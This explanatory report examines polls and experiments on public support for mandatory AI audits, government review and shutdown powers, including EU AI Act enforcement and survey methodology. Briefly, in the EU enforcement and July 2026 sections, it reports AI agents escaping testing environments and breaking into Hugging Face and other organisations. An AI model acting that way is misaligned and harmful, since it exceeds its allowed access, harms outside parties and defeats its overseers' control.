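# How People and Decision-Makers Judge Mandatory Audits and Shutdown Procedures for AI

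## What is being judged and how attitudes are measured

Mandatory oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means legal powers to examine or stop an AI system whether or not its developer agrees. In the summer of 2026, such powers became law in Illinois and took effect in the European Union. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) argue in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that regulation is more likely to win compliance and keep trust when it matches citizens' preferences.

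Polls, survey experiments and laboratory studies give some evidence of how the public, AI specialists and officials judge mandatory AI audits and shutdown procedures. This evidence is easy to misread because "audit" and "shutdown" can each refer to quite different measures, and people's answers about a single measure can change depending on how the question is asked.

### Audits, inspections and shutdown procedures

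A mandated audit is a legally required examination of an AI system or its developer by an outside body. The Illinois law, for example, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of the most capable AI systems use non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information the company provides, and their conclusions apply mainly to one system. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at either of the top two levels. A survey respondent who favours "audits" may have in mind anything from a document review to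 an investigation of whether the company is lying.

An inspection is a check by an authority that has the right to enter premises, or to see systems and records, whether or not the developer agrees. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) may evaluate a general-purpose AI model, which is one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots, and may demand access to it, including its source code. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, sets out the extent of this access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (its learned numbers), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do. Article 92 gives no right to search an office, so this is an inspection of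 systems and not of premises.

A shutdown procedure is a rule that sets who may stop an AI system, when, and by what means. The same regulation contains one. The Commission may order a model kept off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act, and if it finds on initial review that the provider has broken the Act. Such an order would not by itself switch off a copy that the developer runs in-house.

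The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can evaluate models and, under Article 93, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that refuses access or ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says its first choice is to hold technical talks with providers. The powers were first tested that autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*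 expected formal proceedings, perhaps not before January, but a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information.

All these measures are intrusive, though in different ways. Auditors and inspectors see what a company normally keeps private. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. A review that the law requires before release also delays the release by design, whereas a yearly audit like the one in Illinois need not. Because an audit's conclusions can become outdated within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues want fresh reviews after major changes, so the burden recurs. A shutdown order affects everyone who uses the product as well as the developer. A small firm that answers its customers through a chatbot loses it on the day the order takes effect, whether or not the firm thinks the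 AI is dangerous.

### What "shutdown" can mean

Shutdown can refer to an ability, an authority or a decision. On a train, the emergency brake provides the ability, the rule about who may pull it and when grants the authority, and pulling it is the decision. A passenger can want the train to have a brake, dislike the rule that lets any other passenger pull it, and be angry when someone does.

The ability to shut down an AI system depends largely on engineering. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, and much harder once it has spread to scattered machines such as personal computers. The authority to order a shutdown comes from law, as with the Commission's urgent orders. Somebody must still decide, under pressure, whether a shutdown is worth the effects on users and revenue.

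*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" to cover both ability and authority. It refers to the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. The paper presents this as an option governments should build before they need it, leaving open the decision to use it.

Pollsters use the same two words far more loosely. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by an American research and polling group, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question specified no mechanism. The report then sets out three layers at which one could stop or restrain a system:

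- Upstream, controls govern access to the specialised computing hardware that developers need to train and run the most advanced systems. The tools include licences and hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies proof of its identity or of what it is running.
- Midstream, controls act on the deployed model. The developer can revoke access through the API (the interface by which other software uses the model), restrict what the model can do, or apply graduated corrections short of a full stop.
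- Downstream, controls act on the power, the network and physical access to data centres.

Which of these a respondent pictures matters a good deal. A developer that revokes access stops its own service and leaves everything else in the building running, but it cannot stop a copy that somebody has stolen or downloaded. Cutting the power stops every copy in the building, along with any unrelated work on the same machines. Hardware licences affect many developers at once, long before anything has gone wrong, and are probably the least useful of these tools in an emergency. A voter could easily support letting developers revoke access but oppose hardware licences.

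### Feelings, wording and personal gain

Affect is the quick feeling of good or bad that something evokes, such as dread at the sound of a dentist's drill. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks and benefits by that feeling, so that people see what they like as both safer and more useful. For example, a keen motorcyclist may rate riding as fairly safe and very practical, while a neighbour who hates the noise rates it as deadly and pointless, even though both have seen the same accident figures. Psychologists have tested this pattern in experiments on other technologies.

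Surveys usually measure affect by asking people to pick words. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which "nervous" was the most common answer about AI, chosen by 29% of British and 23% of American respondents. In both countries, 17% chose "hopeful". These answers measure feelings about AI, not about a government inspector or the loss of a chatbot that the respondent likes. Someone can fear AI and also distrust the auditor, and the fear might raise their support for an audit while the distrust might lower it.

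Framing means presenting the same proposal in different words or stressing different considerations. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die. The facts are identical, so if the patient's choice changes, the wording caused the change. If the surgeon adds that recovery takes six months, the patient has learned something new, and a change of mind may be sensible.

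Questions about AI oversight can differ in wording alone or in what they ask people to judge. "Compulsory audit" and "required independent safety check" could describe the same measure, while "an audit that delays release by three months" adds a drawback. If support drops when only the wording changes, the attitude is probably not very settled. If it drops when the delay is mentioned, respondents may be weighing the delay, which a legislator should want to know. Pollsters often call both kinds of difference framing. The AI Policy Institute, for instance, counts "mandatory pre-release safety testing" and "federal national-security testing" as framings of federal oversight, although they also differ in what the tests are for.

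A direct individual benefit goes to the respondent rather than to other people or society as a whole. A driver who fits winter tyres gets a shorter braking distance. When she slows down outside a school where she has no children, other people benefit and she arrives later. Audits of large AI developers are mostly like the second case. If they prevent a disaster, the gain is spread over millions of people who will never know they benefited, while a user who has to wait for a new model notices the delay.

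Some evidence suggests that people separate their own stakes in AI from society's. Dreksler and colleagues report that in May 2023, 64% of British adults expected AI and robotics to cause net job losses, while 14% worried about their current job. This finding concerns worry rather than benefit, so it doesn't settle whether people support a rule less when they gain nothing from it. It does suggest that "good for you" and "good for the country" are different questions, and that asking only about the country leaves out personal benefit.

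### How researchers ask

The simplest way to measure attitudes is the agree/disagree item, which asks respondents whether they agree with a single statement. These items are known to be biased towards agreement. Some respondents agree out of politeness, or because agreeing takes less effort than working out an objection, and the item doesn't mention the measure's drawbacks. Researchers can detect the bias by splitting a sample at random and giving the two halves opposite statements. Suppose 80% of one half agree that the government should require audits, and 35% of the other half agree that it should not. These figures add up to 115%, but nobody can consistently hold both views. If chance differences between the halves are small, the format must have produced part of the agreement.

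The direction of the statement therefore matters when reading a result. In an October 2022 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 71% of people worldwide disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. The bias toward agreeing would lower that figure, so true support for regulation may well have been higher. In another survey, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry, and there the same bias would raise the figure. The off-switch figure of 86% also comes from an agree/disagree item, so it is probably somewhat inflated, but we cannot tell by how much from that item alone.

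A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated options, which shows them an alternative and keeps them from simply agreeing with a proposal. But the answer depends on the alternative, so no single result can be taken as the level of support for a proposal. The AI Policy Institute offered likely voters an identically worded ban on local data centres alongside two different alternatives. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when it was data centres with safety requirements and other guardrails.

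Questions with only two sides can also hide ambivalent people. In an October 2023 American survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 49% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. But in a January 2023 survey, the largest group, 46%, expected equal amounts of harm and good. Opinion may have changed in the nine months between the surveys, but much of the difference probably comes from the answer options.

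In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between proposals whose features the researcher varies at random to estimate each feature's effect separately. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people in seven countries pairs of regulatory proposals that differed in their objective, who would regulate, and at what level, and asked which they preferred.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose four respondents each see one pair of proposals. Each proposal has three features: who checks the system (an outside auditor or the company), whether release is delayed by three months, and who may order a shutdown (a regulator or the company).

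| Pair | Proposal the respondent chose | Proposal the respondent rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Outside audit, no delay, regulator | Self-check, three-month delay, company |
| 2 | Outside audit, no delay, company | Self-check, three-month delay, regulator |
| 3 | Outside audit, three-month delay, regulator | Self-check, no delay, regulator |
| 4 | Self-check, no delay, company | Outside audit, three-month delay, company |

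The outside audit appears in four proposals, and respondents chose three of them (75%). Researchers call this share a marginal mean. The self-check also appears in four proposals, and respondents chose one (25%). They chose three of the four proposals without a delay (75%) and one of the four with a delay (25%). The regulator and the company each appear in four proposals, and respondents chose two of the four in each case (50%). Because respondents must pick exactly one proposal from every pair, a feature that makes a proposal neither more nor less likely to be chosen has a marginal mean of 50%.

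The delay does not explain the audit's 75%, because two of the four audit proposals and two of the four self-check proposals include it, so it affects both equally. In a large experiment, randomisation achieves this balance approximately. With only four pairs, the result could easily be luck, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg had 14,239 respondents.

The 75% is how often respondents chose a proposal with an audit over the alternative, averaged over whatever else the proposals contained. It is not the share of people who support audits, because respondents who disliked both proposals still had to choose one. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also asked respondents to rate each proposal from 1 to 7, which let them give both a low rating. A conjoint experiment also cannot measure the effect of a feature that the researcher left out. If no proposal mentions a delay, the experiment cannot show whether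 a delay would lead respondents to reject the audit.

The results from all of these tools depend on who answers. A representative sample mirrors the population, ideally because the researcher draws people at random from all of it. Many surveys approximate this with quotas. Lundgren and Tallberg, for example, matched each country's sample to the population on age, gender and education. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as students or visitors to a laboratory. An experiment on a convenience sample can still show that a change of wording affected those people's answers, provided that they were randomly assigned to the wordings, but it does not by itself show how large the effect would be in the whole country.

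The AI Policy Institute's survey falls between the two. It recruited 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels and weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. The institute reports 4.2, presumably because weighting makes some respondents count for more than others. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that people who join web panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education. In 2023, the institute had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results were very similar. That is reassuring about the institute's panel, though both pollsters could share the same error.

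## American voters on an off switch and on audits

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, ran much longer surveys in February 2024 and in the summer of 2025. Both organisations say they gave respondents arguments for and against regulation. The Maryland group did so for most of its proposals, but not for audits. The institute did so for some of its questions, but not for the ones that produced its best-known figures.

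### The off switch

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% of voters agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," while 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans.

The sentence is easy to agree with because it leaves out who would hold the switch, what would justify using it, and what would stop working when someone used it. The word "guaranteed" also removes any doubt about whether the switch would work. A voter who would object to a federal official shutting down a service she uses every day can still agree, because she may be picturing the company's own engineers stopping a machine that has gone wrong.

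The item was also the last of three statements about control. The first was that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should deal with it (84% agreed). The second was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it (82% agreed). If respondents saw the statements in the printed order, they had just read that the risk was serious. All three statements favour control, so the bias towards agreement would have raised all three figures, and the institute included no reversed statement to measure it. If opinion were really evenly split, the format would have had to move 40 points from disagreement to agreement, which is very unlikely, but a true figure in the seventies is quite possible.

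Age divided voters more than party did. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 74% of voters under 35 wanted the off switch, compared with 94% of those aged 65 and over. Of the oldest group, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of the youngest. This fits the idea that fear raises support for control.

Worry and support are less closely linked when women are compared with men. 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited, yet 85% of women and 87% of men wanted the off switch. Similar shares, 64% of women and 65% of men, said government review of advanced models before release should be compulsory. Women were less likely to oppose compulsory review, as only 17% preferred voluntary review, compared with 26% of men, and twice as many women as men were unsure. The institute doesn't break down answers by how worried each respondent was, so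 the tables can't show whether worry itself changed anyone's answer.

### Required review and mandatory standards

The question on government review asked voters to choose between voluntary and required review. Under voluntary review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models before release". Under required review, companies would have to put those models through a government safety review before the public could use them. Most voters (65%) chose required review, 22% chose voluntary review and 14% were not sure. Majorities of Democrats (70%), Republicans (62%) and independents (62%) chose required review.

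This is the closest the poll comes to a mandated audit. The two descriptions are not quite even, though, because only the one for required review uses the word "safety". Neither mentions a drawback, such as a later release.

The institute also set three broader policies against each other in pairs:

- Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models".
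- Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would be "mandated to implement safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models". The guardrails would have to address extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control".
- Under a "ban", building AI more powerful than today's would be "illegal for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

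Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

None of the three central pairings mentions slower innovation, higher prices or any other objection to rules, and neither does the question on required review, although the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll says that these central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". The guardrails option mentions bioweapons, while the no-regulation option mentions no benefit, such as cheaper products. The 78% therefore shows that most voters want some binding rules when the only alternative is none, but not how many would accept a particular rule given its drawbacks. The guardrails option also doesn't mention audits or shutdown, and a law could impose safety standards without having anyone check compliance.

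### Eight questions about oversight

Some of the institute's other questions did include objections. In its report, the institute groups eight questions as "framings" of federal oversight and concludes that support persists across all of them, ranging from 59% to 78%.

| What respondents judged | Did the question include an objection to oversight? | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative |
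| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails or no regulation | No | 78% | 8% |
| A bill making companies test before release | Yes | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Yes | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Yes | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | No | 65% | 22% |
| An executive order creating a formal review | Yes | 65% | 19% |
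| Government-led or company-led standards | Yes | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by government experts | Yes | 59% | 23% |

These questions describe different policies. In the question with the lowest support, government experts test models for national-security risks. This testing is described as something the government and the companies were already doing together, with no mention of a requirement that companies take part. In the question that got 71%, Congress would make companies test their own systems. Both questions include warnings about slower AI development and too much government power. The 12-point gap could come from who does the testing, whether it is compulsory, which risks are mentioned, or how the questions are phrased.

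The results by party hint that support for testing depends on who does it. Only 56% of Democrats supported testing by government experts, compared with 65% of Republicans, while 72% of both supported the bill. With Donald Trump as president, some Democrats may have been judging his administration rather than the idea of testing. The institute did not deliberately vary who would do the testing, so this is a guess.

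The AI Policy Institute says in its methodology section that it used split-sample experiments, in which each respondent sees only one version of a question, and refers readers to these eight questions for the results. But its crosstabs show 1,006 or 1,007 answers to each of the eight, so almost everyone answered all of them. Six of the eight were also asked in a row, so someone who had just supported government testing may have wanted to stay consistent in the next answer.

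The eight results are still useful because they show that majority support for oversight doesn't depend on one favorable question. Most of the sample backed oversight in each of the eight proposals, and supporters always outnumbered opponents by more than five to two. However, the majority may not have been the same people each time. The shares of respondents who did not back oversight add up to 263% over the eight questions, so it is arithmetically possible that nobody backed it all eight times, although many people surely did.

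The results can't establish that wording makes little difference. To test that, the institute would have had to describe one proposal in two ways and show each description to a random half of the sample. The closest comparison is between two neighbouring questions. The institute first asked about a formal review, after warning that opponents feared red tape, slower innovation and too much official control over products. It then asked about required review without any warning. Support was 65% both times, which suggests that such general objections reduce support for the proposal only slightly. The evidence is weak, since the two proposals differ a little and respondents had read the warning only a moment earlier.

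### How the alternative changes the answer

The largest shifts in the poll came when the institute changed the alternative it offered alongside a proposal. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the temporary ban on more powerful AI, compared with 21% when the alternative was guardrails. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure as "support for a ban".

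Support for a ban on local data centres followed the same pattern, falling from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. The share who would allow a data centre rose from 21% to 47%, partly because fewer people were unsure. Support for the ban fell by similar amounts among Democrats (63% to 44%), Republicans (49% to 29%) and independents (59% to 41%).

According to the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), opposition depends less on the data centres themselves than on whether they come with rules. This is plausible, but the guardrails option combined safety and security requirements with transparency rules and job protections such as retraining. Some voters' opposition may have softened because of the retraining. Respondents also saw the pairings one after another, which may have made the contrast sharper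 than if each person had seen only one.

When the alternative was a ban, 47% of voters chose the regulated data centre, short of the "majority support" the institute reports. The institute's statement that majorities of both parties would accept a local data centre with guardrails comes from another pairing, in which both options allowed the data centre to go ahead. A voter who wanted no data centre could only choose the version with rules, the version without them, or "not sure". When a ban was available, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the regulated data centre.

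Support for required review could shift in the same way as opinion on data centres, though the two issues differ. The institute compared required review only with voluntary review, leaving out alternatives such as a private auditor chosen by the company or heavier damages for companies whose systems cause harm. Another AI Policy Institute poll, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, offered four approaches, ranging from a pause on AI to letting companies develop it freely. Eighty percent of respondents chose mandatory standards, under which a government board would have to certify a model before its release. The majority held even with more options, though people often choose a middle option when they can see both extremes.

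### Respondents who read the arguments first

The Maryland researchers want to know what people would choose after hearing a debate. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call their method a "policymaking simulation". Respondents read a briefing, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and only then decide whether they favour it. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text to check that it was balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available. In 2024, 3,610 registered voters took part, and in 2025, 1,202 adults completed a survey that took about 20 minutes.

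In the briefing, respondents read that AI might help create new drugs, detect tumours earlier and add trillions of dollars to the world economy. They also read that some AI programs had made biased or mistaken decisions, and that some experts feared losing control of AI while others considered that fear an overreaction.

The first proposal was compulsory testing before release, which the researchers call pre-testing. This mandatory audit applied to AI programs that make decisions with large effects on people's lives, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, rather than to the most powerful AI models. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would test whether a program followed regulations and good professional practice, protected data and was free of unintended bias. A program that failed could not go into general use.

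Respondents rated five arguments for pre-testing and five against. The table gives the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing. The 2024 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the 2025 figures from its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **For pre-testing** | | |
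| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 86% | 83% |
| Companies racing to market cut corners on safety | 84% | 84% |
| AI errors have already done serious harm, such as false accusations of benefit fraud | 87% | 84% |
| Companies have used AI against their own customers, for example to reject insurance claims | 87% | 82% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 81% | 77% |
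| **Against pre-testing** | | |
| Government should wait for evidence of a problem, because caution slows innovation and raises prices | 51% | 60% |
| Industry can develop tests faster than government | 59% | 64% |
| Companies are already liable for harm under existing law | 56% | 62% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | 49% | 59% |
| Federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |

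In the end, 81% favoured pre-testing in 2024 and 79% did in 2025.

Each objection convinced a majority of respondents in 2025, yet most still favoured the proposal. Since 69% were persuaded that officials might bias the tests and 79% wanted the tests, at least 48% must have held both views. These respondents saw a real drawback and decided it was worth accepting, which is better evidence of considered support than agreement with a single sentence. The arguments in favour also convinced people more strongly, with 33% to 47% calling each of them "very convincing", compared with 19% to 25% for the objections.

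Respondents' tendency to agree may have raised all of these ratings, but it should raise both sides by about the same amount, so the gap between them is still meaningful. On average, the arguments for pre-testing led the objections by about 28 points in 2024 and by about 19 in 2025. Ratings of all five objections rose between the two surveys, yet support for pre-testing hardly changed. The change in the ratings could reflect a real shift in opinion or a difference in the samples, since the 2025 survey covered all adults and used different online panels.

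The design can't show how much the arguments changed people's minds, because no comparison group decided without reading them. The objections were also mostly about companies, innovation and the government. Only the one about waiting for evidence mentioned a financial cost to respondents themselves. One sentence among several stated, without giving an amount, that businesses would pass the cost of regulation on to consumers.

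### Audits, disclosure and a treaty on shutdown

The next proposal would "give the government the authority to audit AI programs" that were already in use and made decisions with significant effects on people's lives. The government could do this itself or hire independent auditors. If an audit found a problem, the company would have to fix it and distribute the corrected version. The researchers gave respondents no arguments specifically about audits, but respondents had just read ten about pre-testing, many of which also apply to audits.

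They then asked whether companies should have to tell the government, on request, how they had trained their AI. Companies would have to summarize the training data and describe how they had obtained it.

| Share in favour | 2024: all | Republicans | Democrats | 2025: all | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-testing | 81% | 76% | 88% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Government audits | 77% | 74% | 82% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
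| Disclosure of training | 72% | 67% | 81% | 74% | 77% | 76% |

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes support for audits as "essentially the same as 2024". That is true of the total, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Republican support rose by 8 to 10 points on all three measures, while Democratic support fell by 4 to 7. Independents' support for audits fell from 73% to 65%. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and people may be readier to give the government intrusive powers when their own party runs it. That would also fit the Republican lead on government testing in the institute's poll, but the change of sample makes this explanation uncertain.

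Some of the support for audits was lukewarm. Before the final question, respondents rated how acceptable they found the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". In 2025, 70% rated audits 6 or higher, and 78% then said they were in favour. So at least 8% of respondents favoured audits they had rated as no better than tolerable.

Disclosure is in one respect the most intrusive of the three measures, because it requires a company to reveal how it built its product. It also got the lowest support in both years, though only by a few points. The 2025 respondents read two objections to it. Of these respondents, 59% were convinced that handing over data would risk leaks and expose intellectual property, and 66% were convinced by the classic argument against inspections, that the government should have to go to a judge before searching a company's property, including its AI programs.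 Still, 74% supported disclosure.

The 2024 survey also asked about something close to a shutdown procedure, a treaty requiring that large-scale AI programs "can always be shut down by human operators" if they get out of control. An international agency would inspect projects in the countries that signed. Respondents read in a briefing that more than half of the AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and that other experts called such fears unrealistic. They then read one argument for the treaty and one against, and majorities found each convincing. Overall, 77% favoured the treaty, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans.

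Unlike the off-switch item, this question included an objection and mentioned inspections. But it combined shutdown with security rules, inspections and international cooperation, and people could have supported the treaty for any one of these. "Human operators" could also mean the company's own staff. The treaty would then require that AI systems can be shut down, without giving any outsider the authority to order it. The researchers did not repeat the question in 2025.

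### How far the two surveys support each other

The AI Policy Institute presents itself as an independent research and polling organisation, but it also has a cause. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), its report on the poll, describes it as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need". An organisation with a cause may choose questions that suit it and describe the answers generously. The institute's claims about split samples and data centres are generous, as is the report's heading that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". In the same poll, 62% of Republicans chose required review, 61% chose government-led standards and 49% supported shared safety standards with other countries. To its credit, the institute publishes all of its questions and tables, so readers can check such claims.

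The Maryland results are reassuring because a university group using a very different method also found large majorities. The two surveys' figures look further apart than they are because the institute let people say they were not sure, and 14% did so on required review. Among the rest, 75% chose required review, close to the 79% who favoured pre-testing in Maryland's 2025 survey. Opposition was 22% in one survey and 20% in the other. The comparison is rough, since the institute asked about the most advanced models and Maryland asked about programs that make decisions about people.

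The samples are less independent of each other than the organisations are, because Cint, which supplied the institute's respondents, also provided one of the several opt-in panels used in Maryland's 2025 survey. If people who join such panels are unusually comfortable with rules, or with long surveys, both results could be biased in the same direction.

The forced choices and the Maryland surveys greatly reduce the concern that agreement bias inflated support for compulsory testing and audits. They reduce it much less for the off switch, because none of the institute's forced choices was about shutting down a system, and the Maryland treaty covered shutdown only as part of a package. No respondent in either survey had to weigh a shutdown against losing a service, or say who should be able to order a shutdown.

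A policy can have high support even if people don't care much about the issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended a week before the institute's began. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many voters who want an off switch may therefore never hold it against a politician who fails to provide one.

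## Public opinion after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had been testing were responsible, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

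The break-in can be used to test whether a frightening event changes what people want. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about an off switch in June, most of them knew of AI escaping control only from warnings and films, but a month later they could read about a real case. If fear raises support for oversight, support should have gone up after 21 July, at least among people who heard the news.

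A poll from late September is an imperfect test of how the break-in affected opinion, because it also picks up reactions to other bad news from that summer. Outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to further incidents, including one at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and found that the agents had probed Hugging Face as early as May. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in September a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for a slowdown.

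### What Americans wanted in the autumn

In the second half of September, four national polls asked adults about the speed of AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the broadcaster's own poll with YouGov. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents the results from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac University in Connecticut conducted the other two polls. Quinnipiac's figures on speed come from *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report on the Egyptian news site elbalad.news.

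| Poll | Interviews in September | Adults | Views on the speed of AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | Americans would slow it down, but very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | 55% called a slowdown a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | 30% wanted a pause, 47% a slowdown, 14% the current pace, 5% a faster one |
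| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | 64% said too fast, about a quarter the right pace, 8% too slow |

Few people in any of these polls wanted AI to go faster, but the size of the majority for slowing down depended on the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Quinnipiac offered four options, two of which were worded as going slower to allow time to assess whether powerful systems are safe, and 77% of respondents chose one of those two.

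In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose a pause, while very few people in another poll wanted to stop AI. This may be because Quinnipiac's pause had a purpose and an end, whereas stopping AI completely has neither. A legislator might therefore win more support for a shutdown order that lapses after a safety check than for an open-ended one, though neither pollster asked about such an order.

Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Unlike the off-switch question, this one mentioned a possible drawback, but 77% of respondents wanted a pause or a slowdown anyway, so as few as 9% of the sample may have backed the standards despite the delay. A question that named a loss respondents mind, such as higher prices or the withdrawal of a chatbot they use, would be a harder test of support. Requiring independent standards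 is also not quite the same as mandating audits, because the standards need not come with outside checks.

Just Capital, an organisation that studies how large companies behave, found that support for slowing AI development was strongest among the heaviest users, although they have the most to gain from better models. Among daily users, 78% wanted to pause or slow development so that developers could evaluate each release more carefully. But careful evaluation might also give these users a more reliable product, so we can't infer that they would accept a measure that didn't benefit them.

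Most respondents also put AI safety ahead of international competition when a poll made them choose. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg article on the Quinnipiac poll, reports that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half must have held both views. Quinnipiac's figures don't show which aim those people would give up first. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, and 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important for the United States to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

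### The same questions before and after

These results can't be reliably compared with earlier ones to measure a change in opinion, because the pollsters asked different questions of different samples. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans said AI development was moving too fast in a May Economist/YouGov poll. Early in the year, 60% of voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. AP-NORC's 64% would be a drop of 7 points from the May figure but a rise of 4 points from the earlier one.

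Only a few questions were asked by the same pollster both before and after the disclosure, so only those allow a fair comparison. Quinnipiac's March figure for harm comes from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figures on regulation come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging.

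| Question | Pollster | Before 21 July 2026 | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| I would oppose an AI data centre in my community | Quinnipiac | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September) |
| I want more regulation of AI | Navigator | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |

The share of respondents who expected harm barely changed between the March and September polls, after rising 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Quinnipiac's September poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll's margin was similar, the margin for the change between the two is about 5 points, so the true change could be between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The news may have had a small effect that these polls were too small to detect.

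The rise in opposition to data centres is hard to explain by chance, but the break-in is unlikely to have caused it. Bloomberg's report attributes the backlash to electricity prices. The Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy mentions the environment, noise and energy use in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

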